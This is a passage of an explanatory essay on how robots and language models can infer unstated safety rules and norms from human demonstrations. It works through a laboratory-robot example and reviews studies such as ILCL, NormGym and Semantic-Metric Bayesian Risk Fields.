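A warning light above the corridor would solve the problem. The robot could treat "corridor, light on" and "corridor, light off" as different states, and nobody enters the corridor when the light is on. *Learning Context-Adaptive Task Constraints for Robotic Manipulation* (2020) does something similar for robot arms. A person guides the arm through several demonstrations in each context, for example with obstacles in different positions. A statistical model learns how the constraints vary with the context and can then predict them for a context it hasn't seen. However, these constraints are typical positions and speeds rather than bans inferred from forgone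 reward. The method also assumes the context stays the same throughout a demonstration, so it wouldn't cover an experiment that starts while someone is halfway down the corridor.

Without a light, the robot could at least notice that one rule doesn't explain all the trips. *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations*, by Qiao, Liu and colleagues, presents a method for learning from demonstrators who follow different constraints. It might sort the laboratory's trips into two groups, one that avoids the corridor and one that doesn't. The robot would still have to work out which group to follow today, which it could do by watching the staff. If the experiment runs for whole days at a time, a technician who walks through the corridor in the morning has shown that the experiment is off that day.

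### Rules about waiting and order

Suppose the staff also make deliveries to a clean room. They enter through an airlock and wait there for 60 seconds while dust settles. The robot has no dust sensor, but waiting takes time, so it has plenty of forgone reward to learn from. Even so, no list of forbidden places or actions can express the rule. A trip that skips the wait involves entering the airlock and then the clean room. A proper trip includes both steps, so banning either one would block proper trips too.

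Anwar and colleagues limit their method to rules that ignore the past, so it can't learn that the robot must wait a full minute in the airlock. Copying the staff also fails to teach this rule if the copied policy has no memory. The robot's only input at each second of the recordings is "in the airlock", and the staff stay put 59 times out of 60. A policy that leaves with probability 1/60 each second waits about a minute on average, but it leaves too early on about 63% of trips.

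The simplest remedy is to add to the robot's state a clock that starts when the robot enters the airlock. Entering the clean room with the clock below 60 is then an ordinary forbidden step, which the usual methods can find. But the designer has to think of adding the clock, which is hard if nobody has told them about the dust.

A network could learn what to remember instead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (Liu et al., 2024) describes constraints on whole trajectories, where the cost of a trip needn't be the sum of the costs of its steps. A network reads trajectories labelled for safety and compresses the history so far into a short list of numbers, which the policy receives along with the current state. A policy trained without this list couldn't fully comply with the rule. The labels are a serious limitation here, because someone must record unsafe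 trips and recognise them as unsafe.

*ILCL* needs only safe demonstrations. Its temporal-logic rules add words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary comparisons. The airlock rule would be "don't enter the clean room until the clock reads 60". The search works like breeding: a program keeps a population of formulas, swaps parts between them, makes random changes and keeps the best. It scores a formula $\varphi$ by

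$$
F(\varphi) =
\begin{cases}
\text{share of the learner's trajectories that break } \varphi & \text{if no demonstration breaks } \varphi \\
0 & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

with a deduction for long formulas. This resembles Scobee and Sastry's criterion, with formulas instead of cells. After each search, the program trains a new policy to earn as much reward as it can under the best formula, then adds that policy's trajectories to the comparison. The policy's state includes a record of how much of the formula it has already fulfilled.

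The learner received 20 demonstrations for each of two navigation rules and 100 for each of two manipulation rules. In new environments, the per-step methods of Anwar, Jang and Kim and their colleagues broke the true rules in more than 85.9% of runs. *ILCL* had the lowest violation rates, but it still broke the rule in 63.3% of peg-insertion runs. The paper attributes this partly to the policy's training, which allowed some violations in exchange for reward, and partly to counting a run as a failure if it broke the rule at even one time step.

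To separate the learned rule from the policy, the researchers also took 1,000 trajectories that obeyed an example of each learned formula and checked how many broke the true rule:

| True rule | Trajectories that broke it |
|---|---|
| Always avoid red, and avoid blue until you reach green | 1.3% |
| Visit red, then green, then blue | 18.5% |
| Press the roller on the surface between two points and nowhere else | 0% |
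| Keep the peg touching the hole and the gripper at the right stages | 11.2% |

The colours in the navigation tests have no purpose, so the tests are good evidence that a learner can recover a history-dependent rule without knowing a reason for it. But the learner's inputs already included the distance to the nearest region of each colour, which made the task easier. A laboratory robot would have to pick the relevant events out of everything it records. With 10 variables, *ILCL* has 860 basic formulas to choose from before it combines any of them.

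### Rules that require a step

The rule to visit red, green and blue in order requires an action, whereas most of the rules so far forbid one. Suppose every technician touches a metal plate before going to the freezer, to discharge static electricity that would damage the samples. The robot can see people touching the plate but can't sense the static.

A required step becomes a ban if the learner forbids every trajectory that omits it. Let $m_t$ be 1 if the robot has touched the plate by time $t$ and 0 if it hasn't. The rule is then

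$$
c(\tau) =
\begin{cases}
1 & \text{if } \tau \text{ reaches the freezer while } m_t = 0 \\
0 & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

with a limit of 0. Once $m_t$ is part of the state, "enter the freezer area with $m_t = 0$" is a forbidden step like any other. If the detour to the plate adds 1 unit to the middle route, each technician gives up 1 unit by not skipping it. In Scobee and Sastry's model, with the corridor already off limits and the long route left out, banning the trips that skip the plate gains $\ln(1 + e^{1}) \approx 1.31$ nats per trip, far above their threshold of 0.1.

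Required steps may even be easier to detect than many prohibitions, because nearly every extra step takes some time or effort. Habits do too, so if the technicians all stop to chat at the reception desk, the robot has the same kind of evidence that chatting is required. A person would know that chatting doesn't affect the freezer, but the robot doesn't know that static matters and conversation doesn't.

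Oldenburg and Tan point out that negation can turn a prohibition into an obligation and vice versa. They represent an obligation as a trigger, an outcome and a deadline, such as "if you are a cleaner and the river is more than 30% dirty, clean it within 20 steps". In one experiment, a learner watched three experienced agents follow five norms and had to pick those norms out of 68 possibilities. After 300 steps it had found 83% of the true norms, but only 32% of the norms it was confident about were real.

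Some of the false norms were variants of true norms with a slightly different number. Others came from coincidence. The agents never let the river get more than 55% dirty, so the learner never saw anyone move when it was dirtier than that and inferred that moving was then forbidden. Oldenburg and Tan call this an "accidentally fulfilled" prohibition.

The learner also had trouble with an obligation for farmers to pay cleaners in apples. Its average confidence in this norm was still 0.4 at the end, probably because farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed. The learner took the failures as a sign that there was no such norm. In another experiment, new agents gradually replaced older ones and learned from them. A ban on eating too many apples persisted even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations disappeared even when agents lived for 600. Each obligation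 applied to only one role and came up rarely, so new agents had few chances to see it.

### When the robot has the wrong reason

A robot infers a rule when it has no other explanation for the staff's detour, but it may not if it has a plausible one. Suppose the corridor has a rough floor, the robot can sense roughness, and it learns its nominal reward from the staff's everyday trips. The best fit might be that people dislike rough floors. The learned reward then captures the rule's effect as a preference, and as when staff liked passing the coffee machine, that preference explains the detour so well that adding a ban barely improves the fit.

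The robot seems to behave correctly until someone lays a smooth floor in the corridor. It had avoided the corridor because the floor was rough, so it now drives past the experiment. It also avoids rough floors everywhere else, where no rule applies. A robot that had learned to avoid the corridor without inferring a reason would have stayed out of it and used the other rough floors.

People can make the same mistake. A cook who believed lye only softened the maize might stop using it after buying a better mill, putting the family at risk of pellagra. Copying the recipe without any theory would have been safer.

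One protection is to learn the reward from a period before the rule existed, as Scobee and Sastry did with the empty room. But if the experiment has always stood beside the corridor, there is no such period.

The robot can also test its explanation in other places. If staff cross an equally rough loading bay to save 1 unit, their dislike of that much roughness is worth less than 1 unit and can't explain why they give up 2 units to avoid the corridor. Something else must be keeping them out. To run this test, the robot has to record trips in both places and compare them. The test can't rule out an explanation that applies only to the corridor, such as a dislike of that particular corridor.

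### Would copying be safer?

Copying has an advantage over inferring constraints when the demonstrators have no incentive to drop a precaution. Suppose the staff carry samples in a box and keep the lid shut because light would spoil the samples. They forgo no reward by keeping it shut, so their behavior gives no evidence of a rule. But the robot's gripper might hold the box more firmly with the lid open, which would save a few seconds. A robot that plans with a nominal reward and inferred constraints would then open the lid, whereas a robot that copies the staff would keep it shut without knowing about the light or treating the lid as a rule.

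The example also shows that temptation depends on who is doing the task. Demonstrations provide little evidence about actions that would benefit the robot but never benefited the staff. A cautious designer could have the robot list those actions and ask about them before taking any.

On the microscope run, the advantage of copying becomes unreliable. The strongest copying systems now are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written or spoken instruction into robot movements. If they are trained on many tasks, they may well keep the lid shut on a trip they haven't seen. But *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) notes that imitation reproduces only behaviour represented in the demonstrations and doesn't explicitly enforce safety while the robot is working, so even a well-trained model can't guarantee safe execution. In contrast, once the planner receives the corridor ban,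 the ban applies to the microscope run.

Using both methods may be sensible. The robot could stay close to the staff's behaviour on trips they have demonstrated and plan under the inferred rules on new ones, taking extra care wherever the plan departs from something the staff always did. This would keep the lid shut on the freezer trip, and on the microscope run it would at least raise the question of whether the lid should stay shut.

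### Can a language model supply the rule or the reason?

A language model's training text covers vibration, static and light-sensitive samples, so the model could propose rules or reasons that would never emerge from the robot's sensor data. In *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields*, Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues (2025) combined such proposals with demonstrations. They asked ChatGPT for objects found in kitchens, bedrooms, offices and garages, which gave 338 types of object and about 60,000 pairs. ChatGPT rated each pair from 1 (unsafe together) to 5 (safe) and gave a reason such as spillage, crushing or fire. Separately, a small network learned from seven short videos of a person moving objects around on a table what distances the person kept.

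For a pair of objects at distance $d$, the method multiplies the two kinds of evidence:

$$v(d) = P(\text{distance below } d \mid \text{safe, pair}) \times P(\text{safe} \mid \text{pair})$$

The distances come from the videos, and the probability that the pair is safe comes from the ratings. Suppose someone carrying a cup is within 20 centimetres of a laptop 15% of the time, and the language model gives the pair a 50% chance of being safe. Then $v$ is 0.075. The planner in the experiments required at least 0.1, so it would keep the cup farther away. Chen and colleagues also raise the model's estimate as the distance grows, because otherwise a rating of "unsafe" would forbid the pair at any distance.

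The method needs no unsafe examples, but it has to assume that people keep some objects farther apart than others only for safety or because the task requires it. Chen and colleagues reduce the risk of error by looking only at objects on the straight line between where the person picked something up and where they put it down. The person therefore had a reason to pass close to the object, but again declined the shortcut.

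In 16 tests with a robot arm, 14 people rated how risky the movements looked. The table shows how many of the 224 ratings for each method were in the top category, and how many were in the top two:

| Method | Top rating | Top two ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Planner using the risk estimates | 134 | 196 |
| Person controlling the arm | 62 | 191 |
| Vision-language-action model | 13 | 31 |
| Diffusion policy (another copying method) | 14 | 29 |

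The copying methods had about 30 demonstrations and did far worse. The planner got more than twice as many top ratings as the person, perhaps because it left more room than people think necessary. The ratings also measure only risks that the raters could recognise from a video. A language model could probably get the laboratory robot to keep a trolley away from a delicate instrument that is in view. If the instrument is behind a wall, the most plausible reason the model can find for the requirement could be the rough floor.

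*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed that kind of background knowledge by making the rules arbitrary. A newcomer joins five to nine other agents in a small simulated setting, such as a café. A hidden rule applies to everyone, but at least one of the others breaks it while the newcomer is learning. The 50 rules include closed zones, prescribed waiting rhythms, zigzag queues and visiting a certain zone before sitting down. When an agent breaks the rule, a red cross that everyone can see marks it for one step. The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the rule, then carries out new tasks without further feedback, and in each task the shortest path breaks the rule.

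The best model tested, Claude Opus 5, completed the task without a violation 55.3% of the time, and 51.3% of the time in a layout it hadn't seen. It succeeded on 69.4% of tasks with rules about where agents may go, but on only 48.5% of those with rules about how or when they may act. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 44.0%, which rose to 90.7% when the researchers told it the rule, so most of its difficulty was in learning the rule. People scored 88.0%, but that figure uses the best participant for each rule and probably overstates how well the average person would do.

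The finding most relevant to inverse constraint learning is that the models' stated beliefs improved most after they broke the rule themselves, less after they saw another agent penalised, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. GPT-5.6 Sol kept one wrong rule while other agents violated it 173 times without a penalty, and revised it only when its own move received a cross. The laboratory robot has only others' compliance to learn from, and its first violation would ruin the experiment.

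The models did more than imitate what they saw. Li and colleagues took eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra habit unrelated to the rule. GPT-5.6 Sol never named the habit as the rule, and it still scored 100% on six of the eight. Training a small model on related rules raised its success on new ones from 0% to 13.7% at best, but the small model still learned almost nothing from other agents' behaviour.

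*HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could infer hidden rules in text games from demonstrations. The models could infer some rules, but unevenly. Methods designed to improve their inference helped with rules about the attributes of things but gave no reliable gain on rules about procedures, like those for the airlock and the metal plate.

It may be better to use a language model to propose candidate constraints, then select among them by likelihood. The model could generate candidates such as "wait before entering" or "touch the plate first" from a description of the recordings, so the designer would not have to think of the clock or the memory variable. The reward the staff gave up would then determine which candidates to keep. A wrong reason for a rule would do little harm if the robot used it only to find the rule and not to decide when the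 rule stops applying.

### What knowing the reason would add

"Never enter the corridor" and "don't shake the experiment" give the same route to the freezer today. They come apart when something changes:

| Change | Robot that knows only the corridor rule | Robot that knows the reason |
|---|---|---|
| The experiment ends | Keeps taking the detour | Uses the corridor |
| Someone sets up a similar experiment beside the long route | Has no rule against going there | Stays away |
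| The robot gets soft tyres that hardly vibrate | Stays out of the corridor | May use it after a test |
| Someone across the building needs a first-aid kit | Doesn't know what is at stake | Can weigh a spoiled experiment against a person's health |

The reward that staff forgo by taking detours gives only a lower limit on the harm they are avoiding, so a learner can't use it to resolve the first-aid kit case. A hard constraint treats that harm as infinite, which is wrong if somebody is bleeding.

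Oldenburg and Tan note that people adapt norms to new circumstances by reasoning about what the norms are for, but that doing this all the time would take a lot of effort. They suggest that agents follow learned rules in familiar situations and adjust them in new ones. For the laboratory robot, this would mean staying out of the corridor on ordinary trips without asking why, and finding out the reason before anyone moves the experiment, changes the robot's wheels or sends it on an emergency run. The robot would still have no vibration sensor, but once it knew the reason, it could ask the staff whether the experiment is running that day and where it is.
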